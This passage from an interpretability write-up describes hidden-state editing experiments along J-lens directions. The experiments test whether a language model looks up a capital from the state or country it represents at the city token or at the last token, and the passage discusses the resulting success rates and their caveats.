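These patches concern steps that the model writes down. To study unwritten steps, Zahedi and colleagues edited the hidden states shown in the Dallas grid. The J-lens can read "Texas" at the "Dallas" token and later at the last token, and they tested whether changing the state at each of these tokens changes the capital that the model gives.

They edit only the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the state's name. Let $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ be the J-lens directions for the old and new states, each scaled to length 1, and let $c = h\cdot u_{\text{old}}$ be the component of the hidden state $h$ along the old one. The edited hidden state is

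$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + s\,|c|\,u_{\text{new}} - c\,u_{\text{old}}.$$

The last term removes the component along "Texas", and the middle term adds $s$ times that amount along "California". They used $s = 4$. If the model uses the state at that token to find the capital, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento.

| Edited token | US states (40 pairs) | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| City | 92% | 98% |
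| Last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

At the city token, the edit worked about as often as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about another city. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city's name instead of the state's worked less often (65% for US questions), which suggests that later layers use this token more for the state than for the city. A decoy test at the last token could have confirmed that "Texas" is readable there, but it would not have shown that editing it there has so little effect.

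The 92% comes from the best layer, 21, so it may be slightly inflated. Zahedi and colleagues' split-half check, which used 20 random splits, covered only related experiments with single-fact questions and other word tasks. The corrections found there were at most five percentage points, and one that size would still leave the 92% far above the 8%. The 8% is also the highest rate at any layer, so selecting it makes the gap look smaller.

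The failure at the last token is harder to interpret than the success at the city token. An edit can fail because the model doesn't use the value or because the edit doesn't change it correctly. When the model had to name a word's opposite, swapping one word for another along the J-lens directions worked for only one of 100 pairs, while replacing the whole hidden state worked in 80% of cases. So the model usually relied on something in that hidden state that the swap didn't change.

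For the Dallas question, at least, the swap at the last token changed the model's answer, but to "California" instead of "Sacramento". The edit therefore changed the next word without leading the model to look up a new capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token. Their results fit that conclusion, although a different edit at the last token might still reveal some use of the state there.

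The successful edit at the city token used $s = 4$, which made the new state's component four times as strong as the one it replaced. The edit therefore shows that later layers can use the state from this token, but the model may rely on it less at its normal strength.

For the questions about countries, the readout was misleading in the other direction. Changing the country at the city token changed the answer in 98% of pairs, so the model can hardly have been relying only on a memorised shortcut from city to capital. The readout had suggested such a shortcut because the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did.
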